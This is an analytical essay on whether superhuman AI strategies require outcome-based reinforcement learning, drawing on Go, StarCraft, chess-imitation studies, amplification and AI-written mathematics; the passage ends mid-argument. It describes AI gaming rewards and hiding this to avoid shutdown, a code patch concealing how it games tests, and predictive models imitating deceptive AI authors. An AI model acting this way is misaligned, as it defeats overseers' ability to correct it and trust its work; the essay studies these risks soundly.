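Brinkmann and colleagues gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example at the other extreme. Biologists can check its predictions against laboratory measurements, but its success has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. AlphaFold is some evidence against the necessity claim, because it learned mainly from known protein structures and not from RL. But it is not general-purpose, and predicting a shape is not a strategy in Greenblatt's sense.

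### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had tried and failed for decades to solve some of the open problems that AI has recently worked on. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. One claimed result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The claimed result, that none has a real part above 7/8, is much weaker.

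If that holds up, it is an enormous advance. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that others have no Lean version, and that OpenAI accepts some of those could contain errors. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* counts about 300 results with Lean proofs. Because a family can contain several results, these may cover fewer than 300 of the 372 families. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative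 who said about half of the work was published without full verification.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. After only one day of scrutiny, these 17 are very weak evidence of how many manuscripts will survive. Researchers have since complained of nonsensical explanations and of results that others had already proved, according to Tom's Hardware, and some expect the checking to take years.

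Mathematicians also object that a correct proof may teach them nothing. In 1732, Leonhard Euler showed that 4,294,967,297 is not a prime number, because it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Anyone can check this with a pencil, but the multiplication doesn't show how Euler found 641. His reason for trying it was that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64. That leaves only a handful of primes to try before 641, and the same reasoning helps to factor similar numbers.

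A Lean proof can be like the multiplication, with a million steps. It proves the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. More than two dozen Fields medalists had already published an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

A result that nobody can follow can still be checked if it has a Lean proof, but is opaque for now if it doesn't. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

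But the difficulty there may come from the writing. A muddled paper can make an ordinary argument hard to follow, and people did edit the paper on the zeta function to make it easier to read. Experts who studied the earlier results that OpenAI described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so humans could evidently come up with those ideas. OpenAI also reports that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it had shared in May, has already inspired further work. If so, other mathematicians understood it well enough to use it.

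Mathematicians have had the October proofs for only days, so we do not yet know how many can be taught. We expect that many can, because a reader can study a proof one step at a time. The strongest evidence for a qualitative gap would be a proof that good mathematicians still could not understand after years of studying it this way.

### Business, politics and research

Greenblatt's necessity claim is about general-purpose systems, which would have to find their strategies in domains without a rulebook or a proof checker. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that most tasks for language models lack the rule-based rewards available for mathematics and code. They treat the result of each of the model's actions as known, because each new token is added to the text so far. That is true of the text, but when a model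 writes an offer to a supplier, no formula gives the supplier's answer.

Results also come slowly, and luck affects them. Suppose a company's usual way of launching products succeeds 50% of the time, and an inhuman way succeeds 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

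launches of each kind. At four launches a year, that takes 780 years. A chess program can play as many games in an afternoon. If the inhuman way succeeded 90% of the time, about 17 launches of each kind would be enough, so a company could notice a spectacular strategy but would miss most of the small improvements that a game program can build on.

The other complication is that people react to strategies. An opponent's resentment doesn't make a chess move any worse, but angry customers or a new law can ruin a pricing strategy. Competitors also copy what works. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the first people who could choose whom to learn from chose a machine, because they could see its scores. A company that profits from a teachable strategy may soon lose its advantage, so it has a reason to want strategies that nobody can understand.

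A sceptic might say that few such strategies exist in these domains, because the future is too unpredictable for very deep plans to work. If each step of a plan goes as foreseen with probability p, all n steps do so with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a plan has an even chance of surviving about 6.6 steps. Halving the error rate, to p = 0.95, extends this to about 13.5 steps. If the remaining errors come from pure chance, greater intelligence cannot extend it further. Many plans also depend on people who have to understand them. For example, a city laid out on principles that no resident could understand would be a bad place to live, however clever the design.

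A good planner doesn't fix every step in advance. It watches what happens and adjusts, so a small advantage at each decision can compound. If each of 500 decisions leaves a company 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, the company ends up about 145 times as large. This is a good argument against the claim that intelligence hardly matters in a messy world. It is a weaker argument for strategies that humans cannot understand, because the company could win just by making good decisions more often, and people might understand every one of those decisions afterwards.

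Go is better evidence that inhuman strategies exist. People studied it for thousands of years and still missed a great deal, even though its rules are exact and its results are clear. They have probably missed more in politics and business, where it is much harder to learn from experience. A sceptic can answer that Go rewards deep strategy precisely because its rules are exact, and that what people miss in politics may be mostly noise.

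Neither side can point to a clear example. Financial trading is probably the best place to look for one, because prices provide a score within seconds, but that also makes it unusually like a game. We find the sceptic's argument convincing for long plans fixed in advance, but much less so for persuasion or bargaining, where the strategist is trying to influence people's reactions.

A strategy can be decisive even if humans are able to understand it. With good textbooks and a few years, a physicist could probably teach a scholar from 1550 how a nuclear bomb works, but that would not help a king who faced one the next day. The example also gives some support to the sufficiency claim, because it suggests that even centuries of progress can be taught. If so, people could have a great deal of powerful technology without accepting plans they do not understand, provided that the AI explains its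 ideas honestly and they take the time to learn them.

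## Why might such strategies require learning from outcomes?

The best argument we can construct for the necessity claim has four premises:

1. Human demonstrations do not contain inhuman strategies.
2. An overseer cannot reliably approve steps whose merit they cannot see.
3. Something must still pick out the strategies that work from the far larger number that do not.
4. Without demonstrations or approval, only results can do this.

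If all four are true, a model can learn inhuman strategies only through outcome-based RL, in which it tries things and earns reward for whatever works.

Suppose the payroll developer wants a new design for the whole system, better than any engineer would produce. No worked example shows such a design, and an engineer who grades the model's steps will mark down the steps that look odd. The developer still has to separate the few odd designs that pay everyone correctly from the thousands that don't. The obvious way to do this is to run each design and count the mistakes.

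### Testing the premises

People can demonstrate strategies they do not understand, so the premise that human demonstrations contain no inhuman strategies is not true by definition. Cassava roots can release cyanide, and people in South America grated and soaked them to make them safe long before anyone could explain the chemistry. A model that copied those cooks would have learned a strategy that none of them understood. The premise is weakest where human records contain all the pieces of a strategy that nobody has put together. How far a model can get by combining such pieces is a large, separate question.

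The premise about approval holds best when overseers have little time. An overseer who has time to study a teachable strategy can come to see its merit. The chess champions found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its ideas, though they still missed about half. The premise is weakest when the model can honestly explain its strategy and the overseer has time to consider the explanation. It is stronger for strategies that can be checked. An overseer can accept a Lean proof without understanding why it works, but is then approving the result rather than the strategy.

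Finding a good strategy among many bad ones takes information. If one design in a million works, identifying it takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits. This information need not come from trying out the designs, because knowledge from one area can rule out most of the bad strategies in another before anyone tries them. The engineers of the Apollo programme, for example, used physics to work out which trajectories would land people on the Moon, instead of learning from thousands of failed landings.

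The last premise, that only results are left, is the weakest of the four if it means that training must reward a model for results. An example Steven Byrnes gave in a forum discussion turned out to be a good counterexample. He imagined a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and asked how a developer could get a computer to play it far better than any unassisted human with only a few person-years of work. He could think only of AlphaZero's method, which is RL. Another user suggested taking a chess program from before 2017, editing its rules, and lowering the value of a bishop from 3 pawns to 2.5 and that of a rook from 5 to 3.5. The program would search through possible continuations as before, and the user expected it to be easily superhuman. Byrnes conceded that he had picked a bad example.

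A program like this chooses moves by where they lead, even though no training rewarded it for winning. So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that something has to evaluate where strategies lead, either during training or when the system is in use. A model that represented the world accurately enough could propose many plans, predict the outcome of each and pick the best.

In chess, the rules give the exact consequences of every move. Elsewhere, the planner would depend on its own predictions, and choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome favours plans it has overestimated. Suppose a model forecasts the profits of a million business plans that would all just break even, with random errors that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of €1 million. The plan that looks best will have a forecast profit of nearly €5 million. Inhuman plans are especially prone to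 this problem, because little in the model's training data resembles them.

Correcting the forecasts requires trying some plans and recording what happens, so the model still learns from outcomes, but it does so through prediction. It learns that a plan lost money in the same way that it learns which word comes next, without being rewarded for making money. A planner could therefore know a great deal about results without any outcome-based RL. It is unknown whether anyone can build a general planner of this kind that is good enough, and it could still pick a dangerous plan if given a badly chosen goal.

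### Go and StarCraft

Games provide the clearest evidence for the argument because researchers have trained programs on the same game with and without human examples. According to DeepMind (2017), earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals, while AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how this worked. In each position, the network gives every move a a probability p(a) and predicts the result with a number v, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The program then looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations, spending more of them on the moves that seem to lead somewhere good. This produces a second and usually better set of probabilities, q(a). At the end of the game, the result z is 1 or −1. Training then reduces

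(z − v)² − Σ q(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large values inside the network.

The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second has the same form as the imitation penalty, but the demonstrator is the program itself after it has looked ahead. A model can therefore learn inhuman strategies from demonstrations that don't come from humans. Game results are still essential because the search relies on the network's predictions of who will win.

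For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which started by playing randomly, was beating it within 24 hours of training. The researchers thought this suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a qualitatively different way of playing. They also warned that human data may limit how well systems that learn from it can perform.

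They rated the finished program, after 40 days of training, against several earlier ones.

| Player | First learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without looking ahead | No | 3,055 |

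The table shows that a program can start from human games and still reach superhuman play. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, plus human games and some features designed by hand. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it was already far better than any human. All of the players in the table learned at least partly from self-play, so the table doesn't show how far human games alone can take a program.

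After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added around 600 Elo points. Together, these changes could account for most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the finished AlphaGo Zero.

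Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan (bottom row). The ratings imply that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. RL taught the network enough to guide a search, but the program needed that search during the game to reach superhuman play. This is relevant to the idea of a planner that evaluates strategies only when in use.

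StarCraft II is harder for a computer because players build up an economy and command armies in real time, seeing only part of what their opponents are doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar also has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games, then refined it on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200.

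This imitator reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. The researchers then trained it with RL for 44 days, during which it played against a growing league of other versions of itself and earned its main reward for winning. The three final agents, one for each of the game's races, had ratings from 5,835 to 6,275, above 99.8% of human players.

The version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation learned from wins by players rated above 6,200 but ended up about 2,500 points below them. RL brought AlphaStar roughly level with the best players it had imitated. This is evidence that matching people at a long task may take a lot of RL, but it is little evidence about strategies beyond human reach. It counts against Greenblatt's hope that developers can give up dangerous RL without losing much capability, because it suggests that the losses could begin well below top human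 level.

RL also did badly without human games. In a shorter test on a simplified version of the task, it reached a rating of 149 with no human data, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. Imitation alone reached 936, and RL with full use of human data reached 1,540. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so it tends to stop experimenting. Vinyals and colleagues addressed this by sometimes rewarding agents for following strategies from human games, and by penalising them for playing differently from a program trained to imitate humans. AlphaStar's training therefore combined an outcome-based reward with considerable pressure to play like humans.

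### Why games may mislead

A program learning Go has exact rules, a clear winner and quick trials, all of which a company testing pricing strategies lacks. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days of training. A person playing five games a day would need about 16,000 years to play that many.

RL would work less well outside games, but that does not make it less necessary there, because its weakness does not make other kinds of training more powerful. There may be no method that finds wildly superhuman strategies in politics or business. In that case, the claim that such strategies require RL would be true only because no system has them.

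The comparison with Go may also underestimate how much a model can learn from people. The network that learned from human Go experts was trained only on positions and moves. A language model is also trained on textbooks, arguments and accounts of what went wrong, so it could learn why a move loses.

Go programs are also specialists, while the necessity claim is about general-purpose systems. When AlphaGo Zero came out, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told AFP (2017) that DeepMind had shown how to make software expert in different domains, but that this software did not become generally intelligent.

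### Is the claim true by definition?

Greenblatt describes the dangerous kind of RL as the kind that teaches inhuman strategies. If a developer uses RL to build an AI that can carry out such strategies, that RL was the dangerous kind by definition, because it taught the AI those strategies, and no experiment could show otherwise. A critic could fairly object that this makes it trivial to claim that building such an AI with RL requires the dangerous kind.

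This charge doesn't apply to two parts of the claim. First, the AI might not have learned its strategies through RL, just as the old chess program didn't. Second, Greenblatt's dangerous RL leads AIs to pursue inhuman strategies, while the capability he describes is the ability to execute them. An AI might be able to redesign a payroll system in a way that nobody understands, and still make a two-line repair when somebody asks for one.

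This leaves the substantive claim that no other training gives an AI the ability to use inhuman strategies without also giving it the dangerous habit of using them where nobody wants them. Even a very weak habit could matter. An AI that handles ten million tasks a day and uses an unwanted inhuman strategy in one of every million does so ten times a day.

There is good reason to expect that a model able to use inhuman strategies will also tend to use them when nobody has asked for them. To teach restraint, a developer would reward the model for using such strategies on request and penalise it for using them at other times. But overseers can only penalise strategies they notice. If they cannot judge such strategies, which is why the developer used outcome-based reward, they may also miss many cases in which the model should have held back.

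However, an overseer can reject a strategy without understanding it. On ordinary tasks, they could refuse to reward anything they can't follow, and reserve outcome-based reward for tasks where the user has asked for something extraordinary. This would catch a baffling redesign of the payroll system, but not a strategy that looks ordinary, such as a patch that recognises the test shifts but hides this in what looks like a harmless table of public holidays.

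In *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay on why he expects AI to be hard to make safe, Byrnes suggests that RL on automatically checked results makes a model more competent but also turns more of its nice behaviour into a front, which it would drop if it had a better option. Developers can get the same competence with less of this side effect by fixing tests that reward cheating, but Byrnes didn't know whether they could eliminate it. We don't think theory can settle this, because it depends on how far habits from one kind of task spread to others, which researchers have to measure in trained models.

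### Arguments that powerful AI needs RL or goals

Some researchers make broader claims than Greenblatt's, about powerful AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who was first author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, predict that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. Byrnes quotes their paper at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

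Silver and Sutton point out that many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, such as profits, exam results and energy use. Even one might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can take many different skills. To make such agents useful, they suggest training a separate network to choose the reward for each user. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the network would adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user says they are.

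Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. The agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Developers normally respond to such behaviour by switching the agent off and changing the reward, but a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this and hide what it was doing. These objections concern the dangers of learning from results, so they fit the necessity claim well.

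A better objection to Silver and Sutton's claim about capability is that agents learn slowly from experience, since a month-long project that either succeeds or fails provides at most one bit of information. Silver and Sutton could answer that many measurements arrive continuously, as a step counter's do. But the most frequent measurements tend to be the crudest, and someone can inflate a step count by putting the counter in a paint shaker. A developer may have to choose between frequent rewards that are easy to exploit and reliable ones that are rare. Evidence that agents can learn from experience also wouldn't rule out other ways for them to become superhuman.

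Byrnes's own argument starts from where an AI gets its abilities. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he claims that when a language model does something impressive, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have done the same in a similar situation. He illustrates this with admittedly made-up chances that a model will produce a particular difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Information gained since the previous stage |
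|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Text prediction | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| RL from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| RL on checked results | 30% | 4.9 bits |

We calculated the last column as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance increased. Text prediction contributes 95% of the total, slightly less than Byrnes's 99% but enough to support his point. However, this measure understates how much RL matters to a user, because a model that finds the proof 30% of the time is far more useful than one that finds it once in a thousand attempts.

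Byrnes expects this to change as AI becomes more powerful. A language model far more capable than people would need much more selection for competence, and human text would have less influence on what it did. He thinks a different design, which he calls brain-like AGI, is more likely to reach that level. It would use the same learning principles as the human brain and would not imitate people. Humans invented science and technology without anyone to copy, and Byrnes attributes their competence to RL in the brain, with rewards such as food and the absence of pain.

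This argument does not rule out other methods, because the brain shows only that one method works, and the strategies that brains have produced are by definition human ones. The brain is also an odd example of learning from outcomes. Byrnes remarked in a forum discussion that Amazon was the first company Jeff Bezos founded, so he had not practised on millions of others. Byrnes thinks that a person's brain evaluates ideas as they occur, long before anyone knows how they will turn out. This is closer to process-based reward than to a score for the finished company, except that the overseer is part of the same brain and nobody outside can inspect its judgements.

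Barnett and Gillen (2024) wrote *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, though they present the views as their own. They consider tasks that people want done, such as curing cancer, where people can describe success but not the steps to it. They argue that unforeseen obstacles will come up, and that storing a response to every possible obstacle would take an infeasible amount of computation. The AI must therefore work out its responses as it goes, and what the good responses have in common is that they still lead to the desired outcome.

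Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI capable of such work will behave approximately as a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results. They define this with mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing tells us about another. An AI's goal g is consequentialist if

MI(actions; g | later state of the world) ≤ ε,

where g records whether the AI achieved its goal and ε is a small number. In other words, once we know how things turned out, knowing what the AI did tells us almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. A rule like "never kill" works the other way round. To know whether the AI obeyed it, we need to know what it did at the time, and later events add little.

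They allow that the AI could obey rules instead of pursuing its goal by any means necessary, but they expect simple rules to fail under pressure. An AI that must not make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make.

Barnett and Gillen's argument does not fully support the necessity claim, because it is about how a capable AI behaves, not how it learned. The chess program from before 2017 chooses moves for their results, yet nobody trained it with RL. An AI also doesn't need to pursue outcomes all the time to be good at it, as long as it can do so when someone gives it a project. Barnett and Gillen could reply that an AI working on a years-long project would be pursuing an outcome almost all the time, which seems right for projects that people hand over completely. The reply is less convincing if people divide the work into short tasks and decide what to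 do next, although Barnett and Gillen expect human direction to make the work much slower.

Their argument is a bigger problem for the conclusion Greenblatt hoped to draw from his two claims. They choose examples on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took people three years, and they say explicitly that the AI need not be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. If this is right, people who gave up wildly superhuman AI would avoid strategies they can't understand, but an AI doing ordinary science on a large scale could still destroy them.

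## Can a model trained to predict people surpass them?

A model that copied one person perfectly would be as good as that person. But a language model learns from millions of people, developers can run thousands of copies of it, and other software can search through its suggestions. Each of these could take it past human ability without any outcome-based reward. For the necessity claim, it matters whether they lead to strategies people can't follow, or only to human strategies carried out faster and with fewer mistakes.

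### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of chess games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of each record, without being given a view of the board or the rules. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500.

The models' playing strength depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At temperature 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. Near 0, it almost always plays the likeliest move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. A player rated 1,500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1,000, so the model trained on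 the weaker group was far better than anyone in that group.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 can't outscore the best player it learned from if every player is equally likely to face each position, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. Lowering the temperature helps because it favors the most common move, as a vote would. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is often the most common one even when most of the players miss it.

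Suppose three engineers judge whether a payroll patch is correct, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

So three engineers get 64.8%. With 101 engineers, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Majority voting helps only if each engineer is right more than half the time. If a question fools most of them and each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three engineers is right 35.2% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%.

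Sampling at a low temperature is even worse at finding strategies that everybody overlooks. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 one time in 10,000. Suppose people would play some ordinary move in that position 30% of the time, or 3,000 times as often. Lowering a language model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares this ratio, making the ordinary move nine million times as likely as move 37. A low temperature made the chess models better than their teachers, but it would have made a Go model even less likely to play move 37.

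The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players varied less in the moves they chose, which leaves less for averaging to correct. They suggested that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player who makes random errors. AlphaStar's imitator, which learned from some of the best StarCraft players, also played far worse than they did. Averaging seems to help most where people are bad at something.

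Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. A player that avoids errors is valuable, but its superiority is only quantitative, because people would recognise every move it makes.

### Combining what different people know

Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes five mechanisms, the first of which is noise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested noise and two of the other mechanisms. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already know them, and trained language models on paragraphs written by simulated experts who each knew some of the facts.

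Averaging worked very well when experts made random mistakes. A model trained on 100 experts, each with only 20% of the facts right, answered over 80% of questions correctly. Experts who were right about a fact gave the same answer, while the others' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers.

Real people often share the same misconceptions, so the researchers also tried a version in which experts mostly wrote about subjects they knew. The model then learned to give the lawyer's answer on law and the cryptographer's on codes. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts was almost always right. Any chatbot surpasses people in this way, because no one person knows as many subjects.

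No expert could answer the hardest questions, such as where a painter's teacher was born. One expert might know who taught the painter, and another where that teacher was born, but no expert knew both. The model answered these questions correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common birthplace. When the model wrote down the teacher's name before answering, it was right more than 60% of the time.

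Combinations like this can be very important. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil making blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He connected the two findings, which nobody had done before, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. The scientific literature must contain many more such connections than any person could look for.

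But Swanson's idea takes only a couple of sentences to explain. Combining known facts mostly produces strategies that are surprising or teachable. A combination of a thousand facts might be harder to follow, though the models in this experiment already struggled to combine two. Abreu and colleagues also noted that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which a model would need to find a strategy whose pieces aren't already in its data.

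### Is there a ceiling near human level?

Some people who study language models argue that prediction alone should level off near human ability. They argue that a text predictor is good at law or poetry because people are, so once it matches the best human writing, it has nothing further to copy. They therefore think it is a mistake to extrapolate the rapid progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability. Models near human ability could still transform the world, because they would be fast and numerous.

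But predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who writes "4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417" may have started with the two factors and multiplied them. If the number wasn't in the model's training data, the model must find the factors to predict what follows the equals sign. A chemist who reports that a mixture turned blue only had to look at it, but predicting the color requires some knowledge of chemistry. So the training penalty can keep falling even after the model's understanding of the world surpasses that of the writers.

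That removes the ceiling in principle, but it may not take a model far past human level in practice. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, far too little to factor a number with hundreds of digits. The incentive is also tiny. If one token in a million depends on superhuman insight, and that insight would reduce the penalty on that token by 10 bits, the average penalty falls by only 0.00001 bits per token.

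A model that understood more than people might not show it. An excellent predictor that has to continue a chess game between two beginners will blunder as often as beginners do. Its extra understanding makes its imitation of the beginners more accurate, so someone who wants good chess has to find a way to elicit strong play.

We think the ceiling argument is roughly right about what a predictor will write by default, but much less convincing about what it could know. Today's leading models aren't a test of the argument, because developers train them with RL after text prediction. People who make the argument also accept that a language model could exceed the ceiling with extra training on measurable tasks, or with surrounding software that gives it time to reflect. The extra training is usually RL, but the software doesn't have to involve RL.

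### Asking for documents from another world

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined how people could get useful work from a model that only predicts, an approach they called conditioning predictive models. The user writes a prompt that would be very unlikely to appear in today's world, and the model predicts what comes next. For example, the prompt could look like the first page of a journal from 2060, after thousands of people have spent decades on AI safety. A good enough predictor would then write the article those people would have written.

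Nobody scores the article, so nothing teaches the model to exploit a score. The danger is that the model may decide that the author isn't human. Suppose it expects AIs to write 1% of the articles in 2060. It also expects a certain brilliant result to appear in one AI article in ten, but in only one human article in 100,000. Given that the article contains the result, the probability that an AI wrote it is

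(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 99%.

The model would then be predicting what an AI would write, and that AI might be deceptive. This risk grows as people ask for more impressive work. A prompt can describe a world in which nobody ever built powerful AI, but that limits the work to what people could do with more time. At its safest, the approach gives people research that humans would otherwise have produced later. That would be very useful, but the necessity claim is about qualitatively superhuman capabilities.

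Greenblatt mentioned this proposal in his answer to Leong as an example of what might be lost by giving up RL. He thought that, if it worked at all, it would need a dramatically smarter model to be as useful as one trained normally with RL. Something has to pick out useful behaviour from everything else the model could write. A prompt can do some of this, and people can read it, but it is weak compared with training. Since Greenblatt thinks much of the danger depends on how smart the model is, he would consider it a bad trade to avoid RL by using a much smarter model.

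The strength of Greenblatt's objection depends on the task. In Byrnes's made-up example, RL raises a model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem from 0.1% to 30%. A developer could get the same 30% chance without RL by generating about 360 proofs and having a computer check them. So in mathematics, more computing can replace a smarter model. The objection is much stronger for advice about a merger, because no program can pick out the best of 360 answers.

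### Teams of copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different way of building on imitation, in which developers train a model on difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

In the simplest version, a developer first trains a model to imitate an engineer. The engineer then divides a harder job, such as redesigning the payroll system, among many copies of the model. One copy lists the tax rules, another drafts the code for overtime, and the engineer combines the results. This is called amplification, and the engineer and the copies together should do better work than the engineer alone.

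The developer then trains a new model to imitate the team's finished work, a step called distillation. The engineer leads a team of copies of this better model, the developer trains another model to imitate that team, and so on. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, though it also needed the results of its games.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described an idealised version called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question after asking copies of themselves sub-questions, and those copies can consult further copies. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and there are six levels below the top, the process produces 1,111,111 answers, including the final one. At an hour each, that is about 556 years of full-time work. A distilled model might give a similar answer in seconds.

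Mistakes add up in a structure like this. With only two levels below the top, there are 111 answers. If each is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the result is right only 33% of the time. If three copies vote on each answer and their mistakes are independent, this rises to about 97%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

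Nobody can read 1,111,111 answers, so a plan can be too long for anyone to follow even though every step is readable. Length alone doesn't make the plan qualitatively superhuman. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but someone understands each part, and other people understand how the parts fit together. If the team's summaries are honest, a person could ask why the new payroll system handles overtime as it does, and keep asking until the answer is clear.

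A plan is harder to understand if the only explanation for why it works is how a million details interact. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that human thinking is universal, so people with pen and paper could model any system, and their limits are only quantitative. If so, a big enough team could in principle find any strategy. But the person leading it might understand the strategy no better than the clerk with the chess program understands its moves. So we think that, at least in theory, people could read every step and still not understand the plan.

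Spot checks help only with common problems. If one step in 1,000 is bad, a person who reads 3,000 randomly chosen steps has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad step. If only one step in 1,111,111 is bad, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Distillation removes even this protection, because the new model learns to give the team's answer without the steps that led to it.

It is also unclear how much thinking people can divide up in this way. Twenty good physicists who divided the problems of 1905 among themselves might never have arrived at relativity. A chess grandmaster often can't say why a move feels right, so it is hard to break that judgement into pieces and delegate them. Christiano and Amodei wrote at the time that OpenAI had explored the method only in a preliminary way. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), thought the amplification step looked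 less tractable than the other research problems he had described.

In some versions, the team scores the new model's answers instead of providing answers for it to copy. The new model then learns by RL, and it may find answers that look good to the team for the wrong reasons.

### Searching through predictions

Planning is the clearest route to inhuman strategies. A planner, like the chess programs from before 2017, chooses plans by their predicted results, so it doesn't have to stay close to what people would do.

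Suppose a base model proposes a million payroll designs, and a second model predicts how much money each would save. A design that the base model produces once in a million attempts has a 63% chance of being among them, and if it has the best forecast, the planner chooses it. We can compare this with RL by measuring how far it moves from the base model. Picking the best of n proposals produces a drift of at most

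ln n − (n − 1)/n nats,

which is 12.8 nats for a million proposals. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a drift of 10 nats was already enough for a model to earn reward by staying silent.

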